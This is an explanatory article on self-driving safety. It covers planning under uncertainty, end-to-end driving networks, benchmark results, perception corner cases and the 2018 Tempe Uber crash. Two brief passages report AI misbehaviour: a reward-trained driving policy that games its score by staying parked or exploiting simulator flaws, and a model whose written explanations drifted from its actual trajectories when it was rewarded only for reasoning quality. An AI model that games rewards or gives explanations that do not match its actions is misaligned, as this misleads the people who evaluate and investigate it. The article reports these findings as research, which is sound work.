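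However, this calculation assumes the human starts at the same speed, and a careful person might have driven more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping completely from about 15.9 mph (17² − 6² ≈ 15.9²). If the girl had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked just as hard from 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, and 15 mph in the school zone it had left about 40 feet earlier. This estimate is rough, since brakes take a moment to reach full force, but it suggests that the car's choice of speed mattered about as much as its reaction.

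Federal investigators are looking at that choice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the main question is whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around. The investigation also covers how the system is meant to behave in and near school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the investigation in November 2026 but reported no outcome. The NTSB is investigating separately, and its preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, does not give a probable cause.

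Neither agency's published account describes what Waymo's planner assumed about the gaps between the queueing cars. A planner that allowed for a child in each gap would probably have slowed down, while one using the RSS assumption that hidden pedestrians stay out of the road would have had no reason to. By Waymo's account, perception worked as intended. If so, better detection of visible objects would have helped very little, because the girl was out of view until just before the impact.

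### One first action, several continuations

Slowing down for every possible hazard makes trips much longer, but ignoring hazards until they appear is dangerous. Contingency planning is meant to avoid both problems. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and divides its methods into reactive and proactive. A reactive planner changes the car's behaviour after detecting a problem, such as a failed sensor or another car cutting in. A proactive planner prepares for several possibilities while it is still unclear which one is true.

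Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, and there is a gap between parked vans 20 m ahead. Because of the angle, the car can't see into the gap until it is 12 m away. A reactive planner keeps its speed until then. If a person is stepping out, no plan can prevent a collision by that point, because the car needs 13.3 m to stop (again with a 0.5 s response and 6 m/s² braking). It reaches the gap at 4 m/s, or 9 mph.

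A proactive planner works backwards from the 12 m mark. To be able to stop from there, the car must arrive at no more than about 9.4 m/s. It can reach that speed by slowing at less than 0.8 m/s² over the next 8 m, which passengers would hardly notice. If the gap turns out to be empty, the car speeds up again, and if someone is there, it brakes to a stop. Slowing slightly is the right first action in both cases, so the car can do it before it knows whether anyone is there.

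Planners represent this as a tree, with a shared trunk and one branch for each possibility. The planner looks for the cheapest tree that meets two conditions. Every branch has to be safe, and the commands have to be the same in all branches until the car can tell them apart:

*u*ₖ (branch 1) = *u*ₖ (branch 2) for every time step *k* before *τ*,

where *u*ₖ is the steering and acceleration command at step *k*, and *τ* is the moment at which new information separates the branches. Without the second condition, the planner could brake only in the branch with a person in it, as if it already knew that the person was there. The car carries out the first command on the trunk and then builds a new tree from fresh measurements.

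Probabilities matter less here than in ordinary planning, which weights outcomes by how likely they are. They can affect how the planner balances comfort and progress between branches, but each branch has to be safe, however unlikely it is. Even if the planner estimates only a 1% chance that a person is in the gap, the car must still be able to stop.

Some planners also require each branch to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still behind an obstacle. Otherwise a branch could avoid a collision for four seconds but make one unavoidable in the fifth.

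The number of branches grows quickly. If ten road users may each do one of two things, there are 1,024 possible combinations, so planners include only a few scenarios or stop branching after the first few steps. The plan doesn't protect against an event that has no branch. Zheng and colleagues describe contingencies as "known unknowns", meaning that engineers anticipate the kind of event but don't know whether or when it will happen.

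The planner also has to judge *τ* correctly. In the example, suppose the perception software reports the person only when the car is 9 m from the gap, rather than 12 m. The car is still doing 9.4 m/s and reaches the gap at 6 m/s (13 mph). The plan contained a safe branch, but the report came too late for the car to follow it. If the planner places *τ* too late, the car keeps its options open for longer than necessary and drives too cautiously.

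Reactive methods remain useful for faults in the car itself, which the car can often detect directly. Zheng and colleagues mention an emergency stop that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors, for a power failure in which the car loses all external positioning. A safety filter is also reactive. It checks each command from the ordinary planner and, if the command would lead to an unsafe state, changes it as little as possible. Engineers can combine a proactive planner, which keeps options open, with a safety filter that checks its commands.

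### Putting a limit on the risk

A branch for each possibility works when there are a few distinct ones, such as a person being in the gap or not. A cyclist's position two seconds from now could be anywhere in a continuous range. A chance constraint handles this by limiting the probability of something bad:

P(collision) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is a small number such as 0.01. The planner may then choose any trajectory that meets the limit, but it cannot exceed the limit to gain comfort or time.

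Suppose the car is about to overtake a cyclist, and the errors in the cyclist's predicted sideways position follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Only 1% of errors exceed 2.33 standard deviations in a given direction. To keep the chance of a collision to at most 1%, the planner has to leave at least 2.33 × 0.3 = 0.7 m between the car and the cyclist's predicted position, measured edge to edge. For a limit of one in a thousand, it has to leave 0.93 m.

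This guarantee depends on the bell curve being right. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 m, a gap of 0.7 m leaves a 12% chance of contact instead of 1%. Large errors may also be more common than a bell curve predicts, because cyclists sometimes swerve around potholes as well as wobbling slightly.

Whether the limit applies to each moment or to the whole manoeuvre also matters. A four-second plan with a step every 0.1 seconds has 40 steps, and a 1% risk at each could add up to as much as 40%. The true total would probably be lower, because a cyclist who is out of the way at one step is likely to be out of the way at the next. Zheng and colleagues apply the limit to the entire future in their general formulation, but note that planners cannot solve this problem exactly and must approximate it.

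Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors instead of assuming a bell curve. Suppose engineers have 999 recordings of pedestrians that they did not use to train the prediction model. For each one, they measure how far the model's two-second prediction was from the pedestrian's actual position. To get a 95% guarantee, they take the 950th smallest error, because 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. If that error is 1.2 m, the planner keeps the car from coming within 1.2 m of each new predicted position.

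The method works because, if the new pedestrian comes from the same mix of situations as the 999, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. This holds for any prediction model and any distribution of errors, although a worse model produces a larger circle.

But the 95% is an average over all pedestrians. Suppose 4% of them are running children and the circle misses every one. If it contains 99% of the other pedestrians, it still covers 0.96 × 0.99, or just over 95%, of the total. The guarantee would hold even though the car would be dangerous to running children. Engineers can calculate a separate circle for children if they have enough recordings of them. The number of recordings also limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 999 recordings, the method cannot give a finite circle for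 a guarantee above 99.9%.

The assumption about the mix of situations fails when the car enters a new city or meets something rare. It can also fail if pedestrians behave differently around a car that keeps further away from them. The planner can only draw a circle around a pedestrian that the perception software has detected.

### What a proof is worth when perception is wrong

All of these guarantees concern the plan, and they hold only if perception errors stay within certain bounds. Critics can fairly object that this assumes the hardest part of driving is already solved. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first develop their planning method assuming a perfect description of the surroundings, and deal with sensing errors separately.

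They list four kinds of error. The software may miss an object, report one that does not exist, misjudge an object's position or speed, or misunderstand what it means, for example by getting the colour of a traffic light wrong. A planner can usually absorb small errors in position by keeping more distance. If the software may be wrong by up to half a metre, half a metre of extra space restores the guarantee. Reporting a non-existent object mostly causes unnecessary braking. But no amount of extra distance protects against a missed object or a misread traffic light.

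Small errors in position can have large effects too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 150 m away. An error of 5 m is only 3.3% of the distance, yet it can place the vehicle at the side of the road instead of in the car's lane. The car should brake at 3 m/s² straight away if the vehicle is in its lane, but can drive on if the vehicle is at the side of the road. They recommend measuring an object's sideways position relative to the lanes, because this determines whether the car has to brake.

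One proposal for reaching less than one fatality per billion hours of driving is to combine independent sensing subsystems, which would require about 100,000 hours of recorded data. If two subsystems each miss a critical object in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But both could easily miss a strange object if their networks learned from similar recordings. The combined failure rate would then be closer to one in 100,000 than to one in 10 billion. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules of that name, mentions a variant called PURSS that takes uncertainty in perception into account.

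The proofs are still useful despite this objection. A proof about the planner can rule out a class of failures that occur when perception is correct, like many of those that Kim and colleagues found in Apollo. It also gives the perception team a specific, testable target that would be hard to set otherwise, such as detecting every vehicle within 100 m in under half a second.

The proofs are also more useful for hidden areas than for missed objects. When a van blocks the view, the car can use its lidar to work out which areas it cannot see, and the planner can allow for a person there. But if the software fails to detect a person in plain view, it reports an empty road, so the planner does not slow down for them.

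One response is to increase the car's safety margins when the perception software is less certain. Zheng and colleagues describe a filter that does this continuously, making the car more cautious when its measurements are unlike the training data. The filter works only if the uncertainty estimate is reliable in unfamiliar scenes. If the estimate is too low, the margin will be too small. They consider it an open problem how to combine a filter's guarantee with the errors of the perception software that supplies its input. According to their review, planners usually have formal guarantees for physical hazards, but engineers still rely heavily on testing for unfamiliar objects and scenes.

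## What changes when one neural network both sees and plans?

In the classic design, perception software gives the planner a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Engineers decide in advance what the list can contain. In the example of the fallen box, the van's back door swings open first, and an attentive human driver might slow down before the box falls. If the list has no entry for an open door, the planner receives only the label "van" with a position and speed.

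End-to-end driving removes this hand-written interface. One neural network, or several that engineers train together, takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory. Inside the network, information travels as embeddings, which are long rows of numbers whose meaning comes from training. If open van doors often precede braking in the training data, the embeddings can carry information about the doors even though no engineer planned for it. When the trajectory is wrong, the training program traces the error back through the whole network and adjusts both the part that processes images and the part that plans.

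Some end-to-end networks output only a trajectory, while others also produce readable intermediate results, such as detected objects and their predicted paths. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits UniAD with establishing the approach. UniAD trains perception, prediction and planning together in one framework.

### Learning from human drivers

Most end-to-end networks start with imitation learning. The network receives the sensor data from one moment of a recorded human drive and proposes a trajectory, and training reduces the distance between this trajectory and the path the human took. Nobody has to draw boxes around objects, because the human's recorded path is the training target.

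The weakness of this method is that human drivers rarely get into the situations that the network's own mistakes create. Suppose the network steers one degree off course at 15 m/s. The car drifts sideways by 26 cm every second, and after four seconds it is about a metre from where it should be. Few recordings start from such a position, so the network has had little training in getting back, and its next mistake is likely to be bigger.

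Such errors can add up quickly. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second, or 600 a minute, with a 0.1% chance of an error each time. If each error spoils only one decision, the network makes an average of 0.6 bad decisions in a minute. If the car never recovers from its first error, every later decision is bad too, and the average rises to about 150. Real cars fall between these extremes, depending on how well they recover.

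One remedy is to train the network to correct the mistakes it makes in simulation. Gao and colleagues did this with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that can keep its lane and follow a car but cannot turn at junctions. They had the model drive through simulated scenes rebuilt from real recordings. Wherever the car drifted off its route, a teacher program with access to the map computed a smooth path back, usually lasting two to three seconds. They added these corrections to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process, a method called dataset aggregation, or DAgger.

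The researchers tested the model on 433 other scenes. A scene counted as a complete failure if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 m from its route. The original openpilot failed in 247 scenes. Training on human recordings, with the route as an extra input, reduced this to 91, and the simulated practice reduced it to 35. Imitation therefore brought most of the improvement, but practice removed more than half of the remaining failures.

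### Learning from rewards

Unlike DAgger, which needs a teacher that can supply the right action, reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the result. The network drives in simulation, receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions or harsh braking, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

NVIDIA, the chip company, offers a system called AlpaGym for training such networks in simulation. It supports a method that compares several attempts at the same scene. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The average is 0.6, so training makes the choices in the first two attempts more likely and those in the last less likely, and leaves the third about as it was. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says that training in simulation exposes compounding errors that fixed recordings miss. If the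 car drifts, the next simulated camera image shows the view from its new position, and the network has to respond to it.

Reinforcement learning usually takes far more simulated driving than DAgger, and the network learns whatever the score rewards. If the score only penalises collisions, the best strategy is to stay parked. The network may also learn to exploit differences between the simulator and real roads.

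### Models that put their decisions into words

A network trained only on driving recordings may never have seen a police officer directing traffic by hand. Models trained on text and images from many other sources have probably seen such scenes. Sathyam and Li (2025), two Zoox employees, expect this broad training to help with rare situations. Their survey, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, also lists invented details ("hallucinations"), failures on unfamiliar inputs and high computing requirements as unsolved problems.

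A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, writes a short text about what the car should do and why, and outputs a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. To teach it to reason, NVIDIA built a dataset of 700,000 video segments, each with a short explanation of the driver's decision. Human annotators first watched two seconds of video and noted anything that might affect the driver. They then watched the next six seconds and recorded what the driver did. This order kept them from explaining a decision by something that happened afterwards. Language models wrote most of the explanations, using a similar procedure.

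In 75 difficult simulated scenes, NVIDIA compared the model with a version trained to output only trajectories. The car left the road in 11% of scenes with reasoning and 17% without it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA describes this as a 25% reduction, but it is a difference of about one scene, and the margins of error are two to three percentage points. The distance driven between incidents that were the car's fault hardly changed.

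Writing out the reasoning also takes time. On a powerful graphics processor, it took 70 of the calculation's 99 milliseconds. A car at 40 mph travels 1.25 m in that time.

The text may also fail to match what the car does. In one example, the model wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped halfway and never started again. NVIDIA measured how often the text and the trajectory agreed, and tried to improve the model by reinforcement learning, using recorded scenes rather than a simulator:

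| Training | Quality of reasoning (0–5) | Agreement between text and trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model in training only for good reasoning, its explanations improved but matched the car's behaviour less often. An investigator who relied on those explanations after a crash could have been misled. Rewarding agreement between explanation and behaviour helped a great deal, but even a matching explanation doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the decision.

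In June 2026, NVIDIA announced a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, with 32 billion parameters and views in all directions. One use NVIDIA suggests is training smaller models that can run in a car.

### Why a good copy may be a bad driver

Researchers can test an end-to-end model in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene, and a program scores it, often by its distance from the human driver's path. The car never follows the trajectory. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the proposed trajectory, and the model has to continue from wherever the car ends up.

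Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can't show whether a model recovers from its own errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that these tests often penalise good alternatives. If the human driver passed a box on the left, a model that passes it safely on the right gets a poor score.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. UniAD had an average open-loop error of 0.73, the lowest of seven models, but scored only 37.72 out of 100 in closed-loop driving. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error of 0.92 and the highest driving score, 65.89. Across the seven models, there was no statistically significant correlation between open-loop error and driving score. The paper also cites earlier work in which a small network matched the best open-loop results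 on a popular dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration. It could do this without any information about the road because most recorded cars keep doing what they were doing a moment earlier.

Better open-loop tests exist. NAVSIM checks whether a four-second trajectory would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. Among eight models, Wang and colleagues found a strong rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop scores, although some models changed places. Eight is a small sample, and Gao and colleagues found much larger disagreements when they ran several models themselves:

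| Model | NAVSIM (open-loop, out of 100) | AlpaSim (closed-loop, out of 1) | HUGSIM (closed-loop, out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| Lao Siji (openpilot after practice) | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 |

DrivoR had the best NAVSIM score but failed completely in 217 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes. Lao Siji had the lowest NAVSIM score of the four and by far the best result in AlpaSim.

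However, the comparison gave Lao Siji an advantage. It had trained in AlpaSim on similar scenes, and Gao and colleagues chose its final settings using the 433 test scenes. The other three models had never trained in AlpaSim. In HUGSIM, a simulator in which Lao Siji had not trained, WA-JEPA did just as well, so much of Lao Siji's lead seems to be specific to AlpaSim.

Closed-loop scores can mislead too. The original openpilot had the best collision score in HUGSIM mainly because it often stalled, and it completed only 22% of its routes on average. In the AlpaSim tests, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Waymo reserves the term "closed loop" for simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts.

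### ExceptionDrive: adding a hazard to an ordinary scene

Most recorded scenes are routine, so a model can score well on them without having to avoid anything unusual. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests models by editing hazards into real camera images. It runs each model on the same scene with and without the hazard, keeping everything else the same as far as possible.

They defined 21 kinds of hazard, or tasks, in six families:

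- Sudden emergence, such as a hidden pedestrian stepping into the car's path (26% of the test scenes)
- Bypass and gap conflicts, where the car may pass an obstacle only if there is enough room (25%)
- Lane blockages (20%)
- Road-surface hazards, such as a collapsed road (17%)
- Intersection conflicts (9%)
- Signal and rule conflicts (4%)

Luo and colleagues started with 850 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. Pairing each scene with each task gave 17,850 combinations, but most were impossible. For example, a scene without a junction cannot have a junction conflict. A vision-language model selected 3,446 suitable combinations, and an image editor added the hazards. The vision-language model then checked the edited scenes and kept the 3,181 it judged to be realistic and to pose a clear problem for the driver. People inspected 168 of these and accepted 163.

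Once there is a hole in the road, the human driver's recorded path may lead straight into it, so that path can't serve as the right answer. Luo and colleagues instead marked a hazard region on the ground for each scene. This is the area the hazard occupies or, for a traffic signal or right-of-way conflict, the area the car must not enter. They then calculated the strip of road the car's body would cover along its proposed trajectory.

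If the strip touches the hazard region, the trajectory counts as unsafe and its clearance score is zero. Otherwise the score is

min(*d* / *d*ₛ, 1),

where *d* is the smallest distance between the strip and the region, and *d*ₛ is the required clearance. If the required clearance is 1 m, a trajectory that passes at 0.5 m scores 0.5, and any trajectory that keeps at least 1 m away scores 1. The final score is the average over all scenes.

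A separate proximity score, *d*ₛ / (|*d* − *d*ₛ| + *d*ₛ), is highest when the car keeps exactly the required distance and falls if the car passes closer or swerves further away. It is zero for any trajectory that enters the region. Luo and colleagues also measured how far the trajectory moved on average when the hazard appeared.

They tested seven models, all of which produce trajectories from camera images:

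| Model | Entered the hazard region | Clearance score | Proximity score | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.11% | 21.03% | 18.59% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.92% | 19.64% | 18.87% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.51% | 18.66% | 18.04% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.26% | 13.89% | 13.47% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.93% | 10.37% | 11.26% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.36% | 9.52% | 9.84% | 1.40 m |
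| DrivoR | 92.13% | 4.86% | 5.42% | 1.25 m |

Every model's trajectory entered the hazard region in more than three-quarters of the scenes. DrivoR came last, despite its NAVSIM score of 93.7. ST-P3, a model from 2022, did best, ahead of the newer models that use language. Impromptu VLA changed its trajectory the most but did slightly worse than ST-P3, so a larger change did not necessarily produce a better result. The trajectories shifted mostly forwards or backwards, which suggests that the models mainly changed speed and rarely steered around the hazard.

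Luo and colleagues also published clearance scores by conflict family for four of the models, and none of the four did well in any family. DrivoR's lowest score was 2.61%, for bypass and gap conflicts, and ST-P3's highest was 24.75%, for intersection conflicts.

The ExceptionDrive results show that high scores on routine scenes are a poor guide to how a model responds to a hazard. But the figures are not crash rates, because this open-loop test scores a single trajectory, whereas a real car replans many times a second and might still brake before it reached the hazard. Some of the models may also have reacted to flaws in the edited images. And because Luo and colleagues tested only end-to-end models, the results don't show whether a classic planner with separate perception would do better.

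In a second experiment, two models assessed scenes without steering the car. A general vision-language model chose one of five strategies for each scene, such as slowing down or stopping. On its own, it chose an acceptable strategy 52% of the time. When the other model first listed the hazard, its type and a recommended response, that rate rose to 71%, and the share of hazardous scenes in which the choice was not cautious enough fell from 46% to 29%.

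### Tracing faults and combining designs

Supporters of end-to-end driving can point to weaknesses in the classic design. Any hand-written interface may discard important information, and any rule may contain a mistake, like the lane-width limit that kept Apollo from changing lanes. Waymo says its early system of many specialised models became impossible to maintain as it grew, and that it now uses fewer, larger ones.

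Engineers could find the lane-width mistake in Apollo's code and correct one number, but a network has no such line to correct. If a car with the classic design hits a box, its records show whether the box was on the list of objects, and so whether perception or planning failed. A network that outputs only a trajectory leaves no such record. Engineers can edit the box out of the images and see whether the trajectory changes, but this doesn't tell them how to repair the fault. Retraining the network may fix the fault but change how the car behaves in other situations, so they have to repeat many of their tests. The classic design has the same problem to a lesser extent, since its perception software is also a trained network.

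Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Waymo's post on the subject contains no test results that would let outsiders check this. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with many years of driving data.

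Waymo's system is closer to its rivals' than this dispute suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo also trains its model end to end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two parts that process sensor data. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings. A slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes. For example, it can signal that the car should turn around when a vehicle is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. Waymo considers such models too slow and too weak in spatial understanding to control the car directly.

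A third part, the decoder, uses both sets of information to predict other road users' movements and generate the car's trajectory. Waymo trains very large versions of these models first and then trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour, because the large ones cannot run in a car. The system also outputs readable objects and road features, which help the separate safety layer check each trajectory. But the decoder also receives the embeddings, so an object may appear in the readable output and still have little influence on the trajectory.

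In Lao Siji, the network chooses the path and a rule-based layer sets the speed, taking the lowest of the desired speed, the safe speed for the next bend and the safe speed behind the vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed the limit for the vehicle ahead, complete failures rose from 35 to 103 of the 433 scenes, and front collisions that were the car's fault rose from 15 to 76. This limit still depends on the network to detect the vehicle ahead and estimate its distance and speed.

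## How does perception fail on things it was not trained on?

Every planner described so far depends on perception, and perception errors are more likely when a scene is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data.

### What makes a scene unfamiliar

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give an exact definition. The training data consists of recordings *x* with labels *y*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) describes how often each combination occurs. A new recording *x*′ with the correct label *y*′ is a "corner case" if

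*P*(*x*′, *y*′) ≈ 0.

Taken literally, this would cover almost every recording, because no two camera images match pixel for pixel. Engineers therefore have to estimate how similar a new recording is to the training data, and they have no agreed cut-off for "approximately zero".

A scene can be unfamiliar because it contains an object whose label is missing from the training data (*P*(*y*′) ≈ 0), even though the rest of the scene looks ordinary. Schmidt and colleagues call this a semantic corner case and give the example of an aeroplane, which never appears in Cityscapes, a public collection of street images. In *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) searched five public driving datasets and found less unusual objects that nobody had labelled, including open manhole covers, cement blocks and tangled wires.

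A known object can also look unfamiliar. If fog covers the whole scene, the labels are familiar, *P*(*y*′) > 0, but the sensor data is not, *P*(*x*′) ≈ 0. Schmidt and colleagues call this a covariate corner case. Sometimes only one object looks different, such as a motorcycle under a rain cover. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. He says the system had apparently not been trained in rain or construction zones. People can also cause such errors deliberately, for example by altering a road sign so the software misreads it.

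Finally, known objects can appear in a new combination that changes their meaning. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then drive on when the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A stop sign may also be printed on a student's T-shirt. The car could do the wrong thing even if its perception software labelled every object in these scenes correctly.

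### Corner cases by scenario or by data

Engineers used the term "corner case" long before this definition, usually for situations that a person would find difficult or strange. The common scenario-based scheme sorts them into levels:

- Pixel level, such as an overexposed patch of the image
- Domain level, such as fog or an unfamiliar location
- Object level, such as an unknown animal
- Scene level, such as a known object in an unusual place
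- Scenario level, such as a pedestrian jumping out from behind a car

Schmidt and colleagues object that these examples were chosen without regard to what the training data contains. One such scheme classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler drove only in traffic jams. Under the data-based definition, a situation stops being a corner case once the company adds enough examples of it to the training data.

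But a situation can be familiar and still dangerous. Even if a company has thousands of recordings of children stepping out from behind parked vans, the next child will be just as hard to see. Schmidt and colleagues accept that such cases call for careful driving, and that their definition, which looks at one recording at a time, does not fully cover them. The data-based definition is also hard for outsiders to apply because they would need the company's training data, whereas a regulator can write "pedestrian emerges from behind a van" into a test without that data.

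### Why an unknown object gets a familiar name

A typical classifier has a fixed list of classes. For each object, the network calculates a score *z* for every class and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)).

These probabilities always add up to 1. If the list contains only "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", a horse has to be classified as one of the three, because there is no output for "none of these".

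A classifier can also give a very high probability to a wrong label for an object it was not trained on. Suppose a simple classifier separates cars from pedestrians by width alone, and the score for "car" exceeds the score for "pedestrian" by 4 × (width in metres − 1.2). For a car 1.8 m wide, the difference is 2.4, which gives a 92% probability of "car". For a tree trunk lying across 5 m of road, the difference is 15.2, which gives a probability of "car" above 99.9999%.

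This happens because training fitted the formula to the widths of cars and pedestrians, and nothing in the data limits its output for a width of 5 m. The result means only that the trunk is much more like a car than like a pedestrian. Real networks combine many more features, but they can be overconfident in the same way. A classifier may therefore be well calibrated on ordinary traffic but badly calibrated on unfamiliar objects, where the planner most needs accurate probabilities.

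Adding a class called "other" helps only if the network has trained on suitable examples of it. If those examples were mostly bins and traffic cones, the network might still classify a horse as a cyclist.

Many detectors instead score each class separately and discard anything that scores low for all of them, so an unknown object may disappear. Training can encourage this. If a cement block has no label in the training recordings, the training program treats it as background and penalises the network for drawing a box around it. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) says that conventional detectors either ignore out-of-distribution objects or misclassify them with overconfident scores. It proposes labelling objects as harmful or harmless, whatever they are. That would be more useful to the planner, but the network could still be wrong about an object unlike any in its training data.

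Another approach separates detecting an object from classifying it. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, estimate "objectness", the likelihood that a box tightly encloses a real object of any kind. A planner could then steer around an unidentified object, though it would still have to predict how the object might move.

### The errors that reach the planner

Unfamiliar scenes can lead to several kinds of error:

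| Error | Example | Effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A cement block gets no box | It treats the lane as clear |
| Wrong class | A child gets the label "adult" | It receives a prediction for an adult's movements |
| Wrong position or speed | A parked van appears half a metre too far to the right | It leaves too little room when passing on the left |
| Lost track | A cyclist counts as a new object | It has no past positions from which to predict movement |
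| False object | A shadow gets a box | It brakes or swerves for nothing |

Perception software often misjudges the position of objects even when it detects them. In Xia and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, misplaced the centres of correctly detected objects by 0.73 m on average. For most of the camera-only detectors, the error was more than a metre. A planner that allows for an error of half a metre would often leave too little room.

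Tracking links the detections of an object from one moment to the next. If an object moves 0.7 m sideways in half a second, its sideways speed is 1.4 m/s, about walking pace. The software needs at least two positions to calculate speed this way. Radar can measure how fast an object is approaching, but not how fast it is crossing the car's path.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's ADS was driving the SUV, with a human operator on board to supervise it. The NTSB's report reconstructs what the system recorded:

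| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
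| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the system tracked her until the crash. But each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It usually treated her as stationary after these changes, although she was walking across the road throughout.

Even when the software kept a label long enough to build up a new history, its prediction was wrong. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it continually classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

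The SUV was about 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly braking could build up. Even within those limits, the SUV could have stopped from 45 mph in about 42 m.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

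A person pushing a bicycle is a combination of two familiar things, and the changing labels suggest that the classifier did not consistently recognise the combination as either. This error need not have been fatal, because a few successive positions would have shown something moving towards the SUV's lane, regardless of its label. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can no longer avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

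### How much accuracy drops on rare objects

Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO-3D*, measured the difference between common and rare classes on nuScenes. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects of a class or reports ones that are not there. Their own detector, FOMO-3D, combines lidar with two large pretrained image models. One of these, OWL, learned to link words and images from more than 10 billion examples. They compared it with MMLF, the best earlier method overall:

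| Class | MMLF | FOMO-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Adult | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Construction worker | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| Stroller | 37.7 | 40.1 |
| Child | 8.8 | 29.8 |

The detector's average score on the rarest group of classes rose from 20.0 to 27.6, compared with 79.9 on the common group. Another detector, CMT, also scored 79.9 on the common group but only 4.8 on the rarest, so a high score on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that a detector can recognize rare objects.

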